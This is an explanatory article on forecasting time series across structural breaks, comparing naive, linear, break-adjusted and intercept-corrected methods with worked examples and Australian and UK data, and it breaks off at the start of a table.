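# Forecasting after a structural break: do non-linear and break-adjusted methods beat linear models when a series falls suddenly and recovers slowly?

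## What is a structural break, and how are forecasts compared across one?

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's monthly visitor arrivals or its quarterly output. Most methods that forecast a series from its own past rely on it continuing to behave roughly as before. A structural break is a lasting or temporary change in the process that generates the series, so that a model fitted before the change no longer holds. Wars, new laws and financial crises can cause one, as the travel restrictions of 2020 did.

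Australia closed its borders in March 2020. The Australian Bureau of Statistics counted 331,900 short-term visitors that month, 60% fewer than a year earlier (*Decrease in overseas arrivals in March largest on record*, 2020). In April it counted 2,250, compared with 700,370 in April 2019 (*Overseas Arrivals and Departures, Australia*, 2020). By April 2026 the Bureau's count had risen to 644,770, still 7.9% below April 2019.

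### Linear models and naive forecasts

A linear model is one whose forecast is a fixed weighted sum of past values. The simplest useful example is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the value in month $t$, $\mu$ is the mean to which the series tends to return, and $e_t$ is an unpredictable shock. The persistence $\phi$, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of last month's gap from the mean that remains this month. If the mean is 100, the persistence is 0.5, and the series is now at 90, the forecast is 95 for next month and 97.5 for the month after. With a persistence of 0.9, the series returns much more slowly, and the forecasts are 91 and 91.9. In general, the forecast $h$ months ahead is $\mu + \phi^h(y_t - \mu)$.

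ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) extend this in two ways. They can model the change from one month to the next, so the level doesn't have to return to a fixed average, and they can use recent forecast errors as well as recent values. The seasonal form, SARIMA, adds terms from the same season in earlier years, so a forecast for January draws on previous Januaries.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it each month by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If the estimate is 100 and the new observation is 40, a fraction of 0.3 lowers the estimate to 82 and a fraction of 0.9 lowers it to 46. The estimate is a weighted average of all past values, with smaller weights on older values. Larger versions, known as ETS models, add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and their additive forms are also linear.

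The simplest forecasts need no estimation. A naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and a seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. Despite their simplicity, they can be hard to beat. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that the naive forecast is the best possible one for a random walk, a series that moves each month by a purely random step, so any apparent gain over it is luck.

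### What can break

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write a linear model with breaks as

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t$$

where $j$ numbers the regimes, the stretches of time between one break and the next. The coefficients $\beta$ on the variables in $x_t$ stay the same throughout, while the coefficients $\delta_j$ on the variables in $z_t$ take new values at each break. The variance of the disturbance $u_t$ may change as well. What kind of break it is depends on what sits in $z_t$.

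If only the constant changes, the series moves to a new level, such as from fluctuating around 100 to fluctuating around 60. This is called a location shift. If the slope of a trend changes, say from a gain of 2 points a month to a gain of 0.5, the series departs gradually from its old path and is 18 points below it after a year. A change in persistence alters how long shocks last. After three months, 1.25 points of a 10-point shock remain if persistence is 0.5, and about 7.3 points remain if it is 0.9. If the variance rises, so that typical monthly shocks are 8 points instead of 2, the best forecast stays the same but its margin of error widens.

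Some of these breaks change a series far more than others. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, simulated a pair of interacting series and changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the errors, while holding the long-run means fixed. The resulting series were almost identical to those with no break. When they instead shifted only the means, by three standard deviations, the series changed drastically, even when the shift lasted a single period.

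The arithmetic of the AR(1) helps explain this. The model is a constant plus $\phi$ times last month's value, and its mean is the constant divided by $1-\phi$. A constant of 10 with $\phi = 0.9$ gives a mean of 100, and so does a constant of 50 with $\phi = 0.5$, so switching from one pair to the other leaves the mean unchanged. Cutting the constant from 10 to 4, with $\phi$ still at 0.9, lowers the mean from 100 to 40. A model fitted before the cut will keep forecasting a return to 100, which is why linear forecasts keep missing after a location shift.

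### Pulse, step and slow return

Falls also differ in how long they last. On 26 March 2020, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, issued *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*, which lists three main ways to model a fall. An additive outlier is a one-off pulse, as in 100, 40, 100, 100. A level shift is a permanent step, as in 100, 40, 40, 40. A transitory change is a fall that gradually fades, as in 100, 40, 46, 51.4.

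All three sequences begin with the same two numbers, so in the month of the fall the data can't show which one is under way. Eurostat therefore advised statisticians to treat at least the first bad month as a pulse and to revise the label as more data came in. It also warned that the full shape might fit none of the three, for instance if the second quarter of 2020 turned out worse than the first. The Australian Bureau of Statistics suspended its trend estimates for arrivals from February 2020 and its seasonally adjusted estimates from April.

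An invented monthly series will serve as a common example. It stands at 100, falls to 40 in month 0, and then closes 10% of the remaining gap each month:

$$y_t = 100 - 60 \times 0.9^t$$

That gives 40, 46 and 51.4 in months 0 to 2, then 68.1 in month 6, 83.1 in month 12 and 95.2 in month 24. The series recovers half of its loss in between six and seven months. Real series are less smooth. Australian arrivals, for example, stayed near zero until late 2021, whereas the example series starts to recover at once and rises every month.

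An AR(1) with a mean of 100 and a persistence of 0.9 produces exactly this path after a single shock of −60, so a linear model can describe a slow recovery. The difficulty is knowing that the persistence is 0.9. If small disturbances in the calm years faded with a persistence of 0.5, a model fitted to those years forecasts 70 for month 1, when the actual value is 46.

### Three classes of method

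Plain linear methods make no adjustment for the break. They include AR, ARIMA, SARIMA and additive exponential smoothing when fitted to the whole series. Naive forecasts, which serve as the benchmark, are also linear because they put a weight of one on a single past value.

Break-adjusted methods are linear models that the forecaster has changed to allow for the break. The forecaster can estimate the model on a different stretch of data, change the weights on old and new observations, adjust the intercept, or add a dummy variable that equals 1 in the affected months and 0 otherwise. For example, an analyst might re-estimate the AR(1) using only the months since the fall.

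In a linear model, a shock twice as large leaves a gap twice as large in every later month, and the response to a rise is the mirror image of the response to a fall. A non-linear model drops these restrictions by letting its response to past values depend on the state of the series, or on the size or sign of the shock. For the example series, one could set the persistence at 0.5 while the series is above 90 and at 0.9 while it is below. Small dips would then vanish within a few months, while a series that had collapsed to 40 would need a year and a half to climb back to 90. Estimating the 0.9 requires earlier deep falls, which the record may not contain.

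### Where the forecast starts

The forecast origin is the date of the last observation available to the forecaster, and the horizon is the time from then to the month being forecast. Forecasts across a break depend heavily on the origin. The table gives forecasts of the example series six months ahead from three origins. The AR(1) has a mean of 100 and a persistence of 0.5.

| Origin | Month forecast | Actual | Naive | Seasonal naive | AR(1) |
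|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month −1, before the fall | 5 | 64.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 0, at the bottom | 6 | 68.1 | 40 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Month 6, during the recovery | 12 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 40 | 99.5 |

Every method forecasts 100 before the fall, so all of them miss it by the same amount. Nothing in the series' past distinguishes month −1 from any other quiet month, so no method that uses only that past can anticipate an unannounced fall. Clements and Hendry aim to avoid a run of bad forecasts after such a shift, and do not claim to foresee it.

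At the bottom, forecasters must predict whether the series will bounce back, stay down or climb slowly. During the recovery the direction is clear, but they still have to forecast the pace and the final level. For a year after the fall, the seasonal naive forecast repeats pre-fall values and is too high. It then starts to repeat the values from the collapse and is too low.

The ranking of methods can also reverse with the forecast horizon. From month 0, the naive forecast for month 1 is off by 6 points and the AR(1) forecast by 24. For month 12, the naive forecast is off by 43 points and the AR(1) forecast by 17.

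Forecasts of real data also depend on the starting point. In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024) used ETS and ARIMA models to make twelve-month forecasts of Australian visitor arrivals from the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. The forecasts from the end of 2019 repeated the pattern of earlier years because the data did not yet include the pandemic. Those from the end of 2020 continued the very low level of the preceding nine months. Those from the end of 2021 were nearly flat for both models, although arrivals had begun to rise. Both models captured the recovery only in the forecasts from the end of 2022, and the ETS forecast was much closer to the actual arrivals than the ARIMA forecast.

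A researcher who wants more than one test per series can use a rolling origin, which means forecasting, moving the origin forward, adding the new data and forecasting again. Averaging the errors from these forecasts is usually sensible, but across a break the average combines different forecasting tasks. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar also made weekly forecasts of pedestrian numbers in Melbourne through 2020 and 2021. Their ARIMA models mostly kept up with the changing level, but they went wrong for some weeks when the city first locked down, and again for a day or two at the start of each later lockdown. An average over the two years would largely hide those errors.

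The number of starting points can change which method forecasts best. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen of forecasts for the Norwegian economy. Over a single stretch of twelve quarters, the central bank's model did best, and a much simpler model that works on changes in the growth of each series did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three and restarted the forecasts at the beginning of each part, the simple model did best. More starting points meant more chances to start just after a shift, when a method that adapts quickly has the advantage.

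### Measuring the errors

Three measures recur in the comparisons. With $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts, the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{y_t - \hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

In the example series, the naive forecast from month 0 is 40 for each of months 1 to 3, and its errors are 6, 11.4 and 16.3. Its MSE is about 143 and its MAPE about 21%, compared with about 1,006 and about 61% for the AR(1) with persistence 0.5.

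Mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors great weight because it squares them. In a twelve-month test that includes the fall, one error of 60 adds 3,600 to the sum, while eleven errors of 5 together add 275. A comparison by MSE may therefore depend almost entirely on the month of the fall, which no method could have predicted.

MAPE has a worse defect for travel data because it divides by the actual value. An error of 5 is 5% when the series stands at 100 and 500% when it stands at 1, and the measure is undefined when the actual value is zero. In Australia in April 2020, a seasonal naive forecast was 700,370 visitors and the actual figure was 2,250, an error of about 31,000%. Even if the forecasts for the other eleven months had been perfect, the MAPE for the year would have been close to 2,600%. A forecast of 10,000 visitors for that April would have been remarkably good for planning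 airport staff, but its error is 344%. The same miss of 7,750 people in April 2019 would have been an error of 1.1%. MAPE also favours low forecasts, since a forecast of zero can never be wrong by more than 100%.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to get round this. It divides the average absolute error by the average absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the earlier data, months 1 to $T$:

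$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

A MASE of 2 means that the errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-month-ahead errors in the earlier data. Low actual values don't inflate the MASE as they do percentage errors, but if the series never changed in the earlier data, the denominator is zero and the MASE can't be calculated.

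A break also distorts the MASE, though less visibly. Suppose the example series normally moved by 2 points a month before the fall. The naive forecast for months 1 to 3 has an average error of 11.2, so its MASE is 5.6. If the scaling data consist of 24 monthly changes and the last is the 60-point fall, the divisor rises from 2 to 4.4 and the MASE of the same forecasts drops to 2.5. Hewamalage and colleagues show a case with a break at the forecast origin in which a model's MASE exceeds 1, which suggests it did worse than the seasonal naive benchmark, although the benchmark had a larger error than the model over the test months. Within one series and one origin, the divisor is the same for every method, so the ranking does not change, but averages across many series are less reliable. Dividing a method's error by a benchmark's error over the same test months is sounder.

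### Tests after the event and forecasts in advance

An ex post comparison takes place after the outcomes are known. The researcher holds back the last part of the record, fits each method to the rest and scores the forecasts against the data held back. An ex ante forecast is made before the outcome exists. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, argues that a test should ideally reproduce the situation in which people will use the method, and should compare the method with reasonable alternatives. Ex post comparisons are plentiful and easy to run, but across a break they often fail to reproduce that situation.

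Tests of forecasting methods can use information that was not available at the time in several ways. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar tried a model of Australian arrivals with a dummy variable for the disruption, running from March 2020 to October 2022, and its forecasts for 2021 were relatively good. A forecaster in December 2020 could not have known the end date. For Melbourne's pedestrians, they replaced the lockdown days with estimates, and they acknowledge that the resulting figures within the lockdowns are not true forecasts because the estimates drew on later data. Agencies also revise official statistics, so a test on today's figures may use numbers that nobody had at the time. Ex ante forecasts, which are made before the outcomes are known, avoid these problems, but there are few of them. A smaller error in one episode may also be luck, so researchers test whether the difference between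 two methods is larger than chance would produce.

A method can also fit a whole recovery closely and still have been useless for forecasting at its start. By month 24, the example series clearly follows a smooth curve with a persistence of 0.9. In month 1, the forecaster has only two observations since the fall, 40 and 46, and has to guess that the series is heading back to 100. Even if that guess is right, ordinary noise could have made the month 1 value 43 or 49. A value of 43 implies a persistence of 0.95 and a month 12 forecast of 67.6, while 49 implies 0.85 and 91.5.

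## Why do linear models go on missing after a sudden fall?

The example series reaches its lowest point in month 0. An AR(1) with a mean of 100 and a persistence of 0.5, forecasting from that month, predicts 70 for month 1 and about 99 for month 6, but the actual values are 46 and 68.1. New data help only a little. Updated with the month 1 value of 46, the model forecasts 73 for month 2, which is still more than 21 points too high.

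If the fall is permanent and the series stays at 40, the same model does worse because it forecasts 70 every month. The table shows the one-month-ahead forecasts for both cases.

| Month | Slow recovery: actual | Forecast | Error | Permanent step: actual | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 70.0 | −24.0 | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 73.0 | −21.6 | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| 6 | 68.1 | 82.3 | −14.2 | 40 | 70 | −30 |
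| 12 | 83.1 | 90.6 | −7.5 | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| 24 | 95.2 | 97.3 | −2.1 | 40 | 70 | −30 |

Every error has the same sign. The errors shrink as the series nears 100 in the slow recovery, but not after a permanent step.

Clements and Hendry use the term "forecast failure" only for forecasts that are significantly less accurate than the model's past fit or earlier record would suggest. Large errors alone do not qualify. For example, a 30-point miss is a forecast failure if the AR(1) used to miss by about 2 points, but it is merely poor and unsurprising if the series has always jumped about by 30 points a month.

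### Which errors cancel out

Most causes of forecast error don't produce a run of misses in one direction. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, sort the causes into seven groups and ask whether each one's average effect on the forecast error is zero.

| Source of error | Example | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift in the period being forecast | The mean drops from 100 to 40 | Errors of one sign |
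| Change in the response to past values | Persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | None if the series starts, on average, at an unchanged mean |
| Wrong constant or trend in the fitted model | The model leaves out an earlier shift | Errors of one sign |
| Wrong lags or missing variables | An AR(1) for a series that needs two lags | Often none |
| Measurement error, above all in the latest figure | The first count of visitors is too high | Can resemble a location shift until the agency revises the figure |
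| Estimation from a limited sample | An estimate of 0.45 for a persistence of 0.5 | Mainly wider scatter |
| Unpredictable shocks | A storm closes an airport | Wider scatter |

The algebra of the AR(1) shows why the mean matters so much. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive the error of a forecast made $h$ months ahead after a break. Hats mark the model's estimates, stars mark the true values after the break, and $y_T$ is the last observation:

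$$y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h} = \underbrace{(1-\hat\phi^{h})(\mu^{*}-\hat\mu)}_{\text{wrong mean}} + \underbrace{(\phi^{*h}-\hat\phi^{h})(y_T-\mu^{*})}_{\text{wrong persistence}} + \text{later shocks}$$

After a permanent step to 40, the series is already at its new mean, so the persistence part is zero. The wrong mean contributes $(1-0.5)\times(40-100)=-30$ one month ahead and about −59 six months ahead, because a longer forecast depends more on the mean. In the slow recovery, the mean is still 100, so the mean part is zero and the persistence part is $(0.9-0.5)\times(40-100)=-24$.

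The formula also explains how a wrong value for persistence can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the true persistence is 0.9 but the analyst uses 0.5. In calm months the series is 2 points above its mean about as often as it is 2 points below, so the forecast is 0.8 too low about as often as it is 0.8 too high. After the fall, when the series is 60 points below its mean, the same mistake makes the forecast 24 points too high, and the forecasts stay too high throughout the recovery. Castle and colleagues added this case to the older taxonomy, which had concentrated on shifts at the forecast origin. They considered a series still moving towards a new mean, whereas the gap in the example series comes from a single large shock, but the arithmetic is the same.

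Missing variables work in a similar way. Suppose visitor numbers depend on the exchange rate, but the model omits it. While the exchange rate fluctuates around a steady average, the model's constant includes the rate's average effect, and the fluctuations add to the scatter. They added just as much scatter in the years used for fitting, so the model forecasts about as well as it fits. Clements and Hendry conclude that misspecification cannot by itself explain forecast failure when nothing has changed, and they say much the same of imprecise estimates and overfitting (fitting accidental features of the past).

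That holds only while the averages don't change. If the omitted exchange rate moves to a new average, the forecasts miss the resulting shift in visitor numbers. If a model includes an irrelevant variable that shifts, the forecasts move even though visitor numbers haven't. Omitting a trend causes errors even without a break, because the gap between the model and the data widens every month.

### Correcting towards the wrong level

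Subtracting last month's value from both sides of the AR(1) gives

$$y_t-y_{t-1} = -(1-\phi)(y_{t-1}-\mu)+e_t$$

In this form, the model forecasts a change that closes part of the gap between the series and its mean. Economists call models with this property equilibrium-correction models. They include most regressions and vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the variables. In the larger models, the equilibrium is usually a relationship between variables, such as the ratio of money holdings to income.

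The correction is useful while the equilibrium holds, but after a shift it causes the error, because the model treats the new normal level as a temporary departure from the old one. In the permanent step, the model forecasts a rise of 30 points every month for a series that isn't moving. Clements and Hendry prove more generally, for systems of several variables, that the average one-step error equals the speed of correction times the shift in the equilibrium, and that it is the same size one period later.

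Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, argues that forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after an equilibrium shift. British money holdings are an example. In 1984 UK banks began to pay interest on everyday deposits, which gave people reason to hold more of their wealth in M1, a narrow measure of money. Clements and Hendry fitted a four-variable model to data from 1964 to mid-1985 and forecast the next four years. The model's money equation had been stable for almost a decade. Its one-quarter-ahead forecasts showed real M1 falling during the fastest rise on record, and almost all of the outcomes lay outside the 95% intervals.

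The model had no variable for the interest paid on M1 itself. That rate was zero until 1984, so no test on the earlier data could have shown that it mattered. If the forecasters had added it once the rules changed, the same equation might have stayed constant. Whether a change is a structural break therefore depends partly on the model, because a change that breaks one model may be an ordinary movement in a variable that another model includes.

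Hendry uses rounded numbers from this episode to show how the errors build up. Suppose money holdings close 10% of the gap to equilibrium each quarter, typical shocks are 1.5%, and the equilibrium rises by half of the money stock. The forecast of next quarter's growth is then 5 percentage points too low. For quarters further ahead, the growth error shrinks towards zero, while the error in the level accumulates to 50%, or 33 times the size of a typical shock. The errors follow the same pattern after the permanent step. Forecasting from month 0, the AR(1) misses the monthly change by 30, 15 and 7.5 points, and the level by 30, 45 and 52.5. Scoring only the monthly changes would make the forecasts seem more accurate further ahead.

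Long runs of misses also occur in published forecasts. Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, cites the five-year productivity forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, as an example. Forecasters can reduce such errors by adjusting a model's intercept or differencing the model, but only after the shift has appeared in the data.

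### How a break distorts the estimates

Re-estimating the old coefficients on data that include the fall creates a separate problem, because an unmodelled level shift makes the series look more persistent than it is.

*Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models* (Hillebrand, 2004) gives a geometric reason. In a plot of each month's value against the previous month's, the points cluster around (100, 100) before the shift and (40, 40) after it. Both clusters lie on the diagonal where the two months' values are equal, so a line fitted to all the points has a slope close to 1. That slope is the estimated persistence. In one of Hillebrand's simulations, the series had three stretches of 3,000 observations with different means. The estimate was about 0.30 within each stretch and 0.98 for the whole sample.

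Much shorter records show the same distortion. Suppose a monthly series stays around 100 for 48 months and then around 40 for another 48, with a persistence of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 within each half. Least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, gives a persistence of about 0.98 for the full record. A disturbance of 4 points then looks almost permanent, although half of it is gone in a month.

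A persistence of exactly 1 is a unit root, meaning shocks never fade. Analysts commonly test for one to decide whether to fit an ARIMA model to levels or to changes. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series really fluctuates around a trend with a single break, however long the record. Perron then built tests that allow for a break and applied them to 14 US economic series that Nelson and Plosser had studied. With a drop in level allowed in 1929, the tests clearly rejected a unit root in 11 of them. As Perron states, this result depends on treating the 1929 crash as an outside event rather than as one of the usual shocks.

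Unit root tests are less likely to correctly reject a unit root when the mean of a series shifts by a large amount. In *Unit Root Tests and Mean Shifts*, Edmonds, O'Brien and Podivinsky (1992) simulated series of 100 observations and moved the mean partway through. Shifts of up to one standard deviation of the monthly shocks made little difference. With a true persistence of 0.8 and no trend, a shift of two standard deviations roughly halved most tests' chance of correctly rejecting a unit root, and a shift of four reduced it almost to nothing. Shifts near the middle of these series did more harm than shifts near either end. The collapses in travel in 2020 were far larger than four standard deviations of ordinary monthly shocks.

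Right after a fall, before a second cluster has formed, the estimated persistence can be too low or too high, because least squares, like the MSE, gives great weight to a single very large miss. Suppose an analyst has 48 calm months around 100, again with a standard deviation of 2 and a persistence of 0.5, and re-estimates the AR(1) as soon as the value of 40 arrives. If the last calm month was 102, the fall looks like a response to a slightly high value, and the estimated persistence drops to about −0.1. If it was 98, the estimate jumps to about 1.1. The forecast for month 1 is then roughly 107 in the first case and 32 in the second.

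Estimates from real data are also sensitive to single months. Castle and colleagues fitted an AR(1) to the logarithm of monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020. With dummy variables for March and April 2020, the estimated persistence was 0.786, and adding a dummy for May lowered it to 0.701. After six months, 24% of a shock remains under the higher estimate and 12% under the lower.

A sudden fall also distorts estimates of the seasonal pattern. If four Aprils have 700,000 visitors each and a fifth has 2,250, the Australian figure for April 2020, the average is about 560,000. A forecaster who uses that average as the normal level for April will forecast 20% too low in every later April that is normal. Removing such observations would avoid this error, but it would also remove the only evidence of what a collapse looks like.

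### Old breaks

A shift can damage forecasts long after it has happened. Castle and colleagues modelled the UK unemployment rate on annual data from 1862 to 2009 and then forecast the following years. With no allowance for breaks, the model's forecasts had a root mean square error (the square root of the MSE) of 0.67 percentage points. They then used an automatic search to add step dummies, which switch off after a given date. The dummies greatly improved the fit to the past but barely reduced the forecast error, to 0.65 percentage points.

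The error fell to 0.40 when they allowed the response to the previous year's unemployment to change in 1974, the time of the first oil crisis, even though that was more than three decades before the first forecast. An equation that ignores the change has to use one set of coefficients for both periods, and it fits neither well. All three versions also use the current year's value of a measure of how profitable it is to hire, so these were not true forecasts, but comparing the versions is still informative because they shared that advantage.

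The same paper also has a counterexample, in which modelling breaks improved an equation's fit but made its forecasts worse. For UK wage growth from 2010 to 2018, an equation that ignored all earlier breaks had a forecast error of 1.89 percentage points. Adding dummies for the breaks raised the error to 3.36, and allowing some of the breaks to alter the response to past inflation lowered it only to 2.59. A plain AR(1) had the smallest error, at 1.68.

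### When a plain linear model survives

In the UK GDP example, the AR(1) fitted to 2019 and 2020 described those years very badly because they included the largest fall in UK GDP on record. But its one-month-ahead forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were good, and far more accurate than its fit to the earlier data. A version with seven dummies for the lockdown months fitted the past closely but forecast badly. The example is an extreme case of the point in Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting economic processes* (1998) that in-sample fit may be a poor guide to forecasting when the parameters are not constant.

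Castle and colleagues attribute the AR(1)'s success to bias in its estimated persistence. Least squares pushes the estimate towards 1 to reduce the errors caused by the unmodelled shift in the mean. A model with a persistence near 1 forecasts roughly no change, so the outdated mean has little influence. It probably also helped that British output was returning to roughly its old level, so the old mean was not far wrong, and that each forecast was for only one month ahead.

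The table shows how strongly forecasts for the example series depend on the horizon. The forecasts start from 40 in month 0 and use a mean of 100 with three different values of the persistence.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, persistence 0.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Forecast, persistence 0.9 | 46.0 | 83.1 |
| Forecast, persistence 0.98 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| Actual, slow recovery | 46.0 | 83.1 |
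| Actual, permanent step | 40.0 | 40.0 |

After a permanent step, the model with a persistence of 0.98 forecasts well one month ahead and tolerably a year ahead. In a slow recovery, its forecast is only 5 points too low for month 1 but 30 points too low for month 12. Of the three persistence values, only 0.9 gives accurate forecasts of the slow recovery.

Re-estimation can bring the model close to that value quickly. If the model is re-estimated on the 48 calm months, with the last at exactly 100, plus months 0 and 1 of the example series, the estimated persistence is about 0.86. The gap at month 0 is so large that the move from 40 to 46 nearly determines the slope. The forecast for month 12 is then 82.5, close to the actual 83.1. If the series had stayed at 40 in month 1, the estimate would have been about 0.95 and the forecast for month 2 about 41.5, instead of the 70 that the old coefficients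 give. Hendry makes the general point that updating the estimates after a shift drives the correction towards zero, which leaves a model of changes.

But that good forecast for month 12 used only a single pair of months, and a few points of noise in month 1 would have made it inaccurate. Castle and colleagues found similar unreliability when they simulated 10,000 short series for each of several kinds of break. The plain AR(1) gave the best one-step forecasts in some settings and the worst in others, depending on which coefficients had changed and by how much, which a forecaster rarely knows in the first months after a fall.

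## Can a linear model be corrected once the fall has been seen?

Re-estimating a model just after a fall is unreliable because there are so few new observations. A forecaster can instead keep the old coefficients and use the model's latest errors to correct the forecast. Macroeconomic forecasters did this long before anyone explained why it helps. The practice went by names such as "add factors" and "con adjustments" (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026, *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*).

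### Adding the latest error

An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast:

$$\tilde y_{T+1} = \hat y_{T+1} + (y_T - \hat y_T)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's own forecast and $\tilde y$ is the corrected one. In the example series, the AR(1) with persistence 0.5 had an error of −24 in month 1 and forecast 73 for month 2. Adding the error lowers that forecast to 49, close to the actual 51.4. If the forecaster makes this correction every month, the one-month-ahead errors are a ninth the size of the uncorrected ones throughout the recovery.

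The forecaster also has to decide how much of the correction to apply in later months. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, consider applying it once, letting it fade, and holding it at full size. The table compares these options on the example series, with all forecasts made in month 1.

| Correction of −24 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 7 | Month 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
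| None | 73.0 | 86.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Applied once | 49.0 | 74.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Halved each month | 49.0 | 62.5 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| Reduced by 10% each month | 49.0 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 83.1 |
| Held | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Actual | 51.4 | 56.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Holding the correction lowers the model's constant from 50 to 26 and its mean from 100 to 52. This treats the fall as permanent, so the forecasts level off at 52 and miss the recovery. They are more accurate than the uncorrected forecasts through month 8 but less accurate after that. Reducing the correction by 10% a month works well at every horizon, but only because 10% happens to be the speed of the recovery, which nobody knows in month 1.

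### Forecasting from a differenced model

A second remedy is to difference the fitted model, which means subtracting its equation for this month from its equation for next month. For the AR(1), this gives

$$\tilde y_{T+1} = y_T + \hat\phi\,(y_T - y_{T-1})$$

The mean has dropped out of the equation, so it can no longer pull the forecast towards the old level. The forecast for month 2 is 46 plus half of the latest rise of 6, which is again 49. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, prove that differencing a fitted model in this way always gives the same one-step forecast as adding its last error. In the AR(1), the forecasts further ahead also match those made by adding the same correction at every step. This differs from the usual differencing in ARIMA models, where the analyst differences the data before estimating anything.

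Neither correction helps immediately after a sudden fall. In month 0 the latest change is −60, so the differenced model forecasts a further fall of 30, to 10, for month 1. The actual value is 46, so the uncorrected forecast of 70 is closer. The differenced model's forecasts for later months fall towards −20, which is impossible for a count of visitors. The correction becomes useful only in month 1, when the forecaster has a second observation after the fall.

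A gradual slide is easier to correct for. Suppose the mean drops from 100 to 40 and the series covers half of the remaining distance each month, passing through 70, 55 and 47.5. The uncorrected and differenced models both forecast 100 for the first month and miss by 30. The uncorrected model keeps missing by 30, while the differenced model is exactly right from the second month on. In *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon (2012) derive this result for the average error. If the persistence also changes, the differenced model still misses in the second period, but usually by much less than in the first.

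Differenced forecasts are also more sensitive to errors in the data. The latest observation has a weight of 0.5 in the original AR(1) forecast and 1.5 in the differenced one. If a statistical agency first reports 46 for month 1 and later revises it to 50, the error shifts the original forecast by 2 points and the differenced one by 6. Castle and colleagues note that a break and a measurement error look alike at first but require adjustments in opposite directions.

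The third remedy replaces the single latest values with short averages. In the version that Castle and colleagues apply to growth rates, the forecast is

$$\tilde y_{T+1} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r-1} y_{T-i} + \hat\phi\left(y_T - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_{T-i}\right)$$

With $r = m = 1$, this is the differenced model. If the averages cover the whole sample, it is close to the original model with its fixed mean. Values of 2 or 4 are a compromise that reduces the influence of any single month.

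However, averaging delays the adjustment. With $r = m = 2$, the forecast of the example series made in month 1 still uses the value of 100 from before the fall, so it gives 31 for month 2, more than 20 points too low. The forecast made in month 2 no longer uses that value and gives 52.9 for month 3, against an actual value of 56.3.

### What a correction costs when nothing has shifted

In a calm month, the latest error is just chance, so adding it to the next forecast only adds noise. The error of the corrected forecast is $e_{T+1} - e_T$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. If typical shocks are 2 points, the typical one-month-ahead error rises from 2 to 2.8.

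The correction adds more error variance at longer horizons if the forecaster keeps applying it. Clements and Hendry show that the variance then more than doubles. For the AR(1) with a persistence of 0.5, it is about four times as large a year ahead as it would be without the correction, and the typical error rises from 2.3 to 4.6 points.

Using the average of the last four errors reduces the one-step variance from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.25\sigma^2$. But this works properly only if the break is at least four periods old, since otherwise the average includes errors from before it.

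After a permanent shift, the correction reduces the mean squared error one month ahead if the bias it removes is larger than a typical shock. If a typical shock is 2 points, correcting a bias of 24 points reduces the error, but correcting a bias of 1 point does not.

Hendry and Mizon use an artificial series with no break to illustrate the loss of accuracy from using a differenced device when it isn't needed. The root mean square error of ten forecasts was 0.87 for the correct equation and 1.0 for a differenced device that also left out a relevant variable. The loss is modest, though the result comes from a single simulated series.

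### Tests on British data before 2020

Clements and Hendry tested corrections on a three-variable model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data up to 1979 and forecast up to twelve quarters ahead from every quarter until 1992. The long-run relationship between the variables appears to have changed in the 1980s, and the model kept correcting towards the old one. The table gives the forecasts' root mean square errors, in per cent, implied by their biases and standard deviations. The corrections stay in place over the whole forecast.

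| Quarters ahead | Wages: none | Latest error | Average of four | Prices: none | Latest error | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
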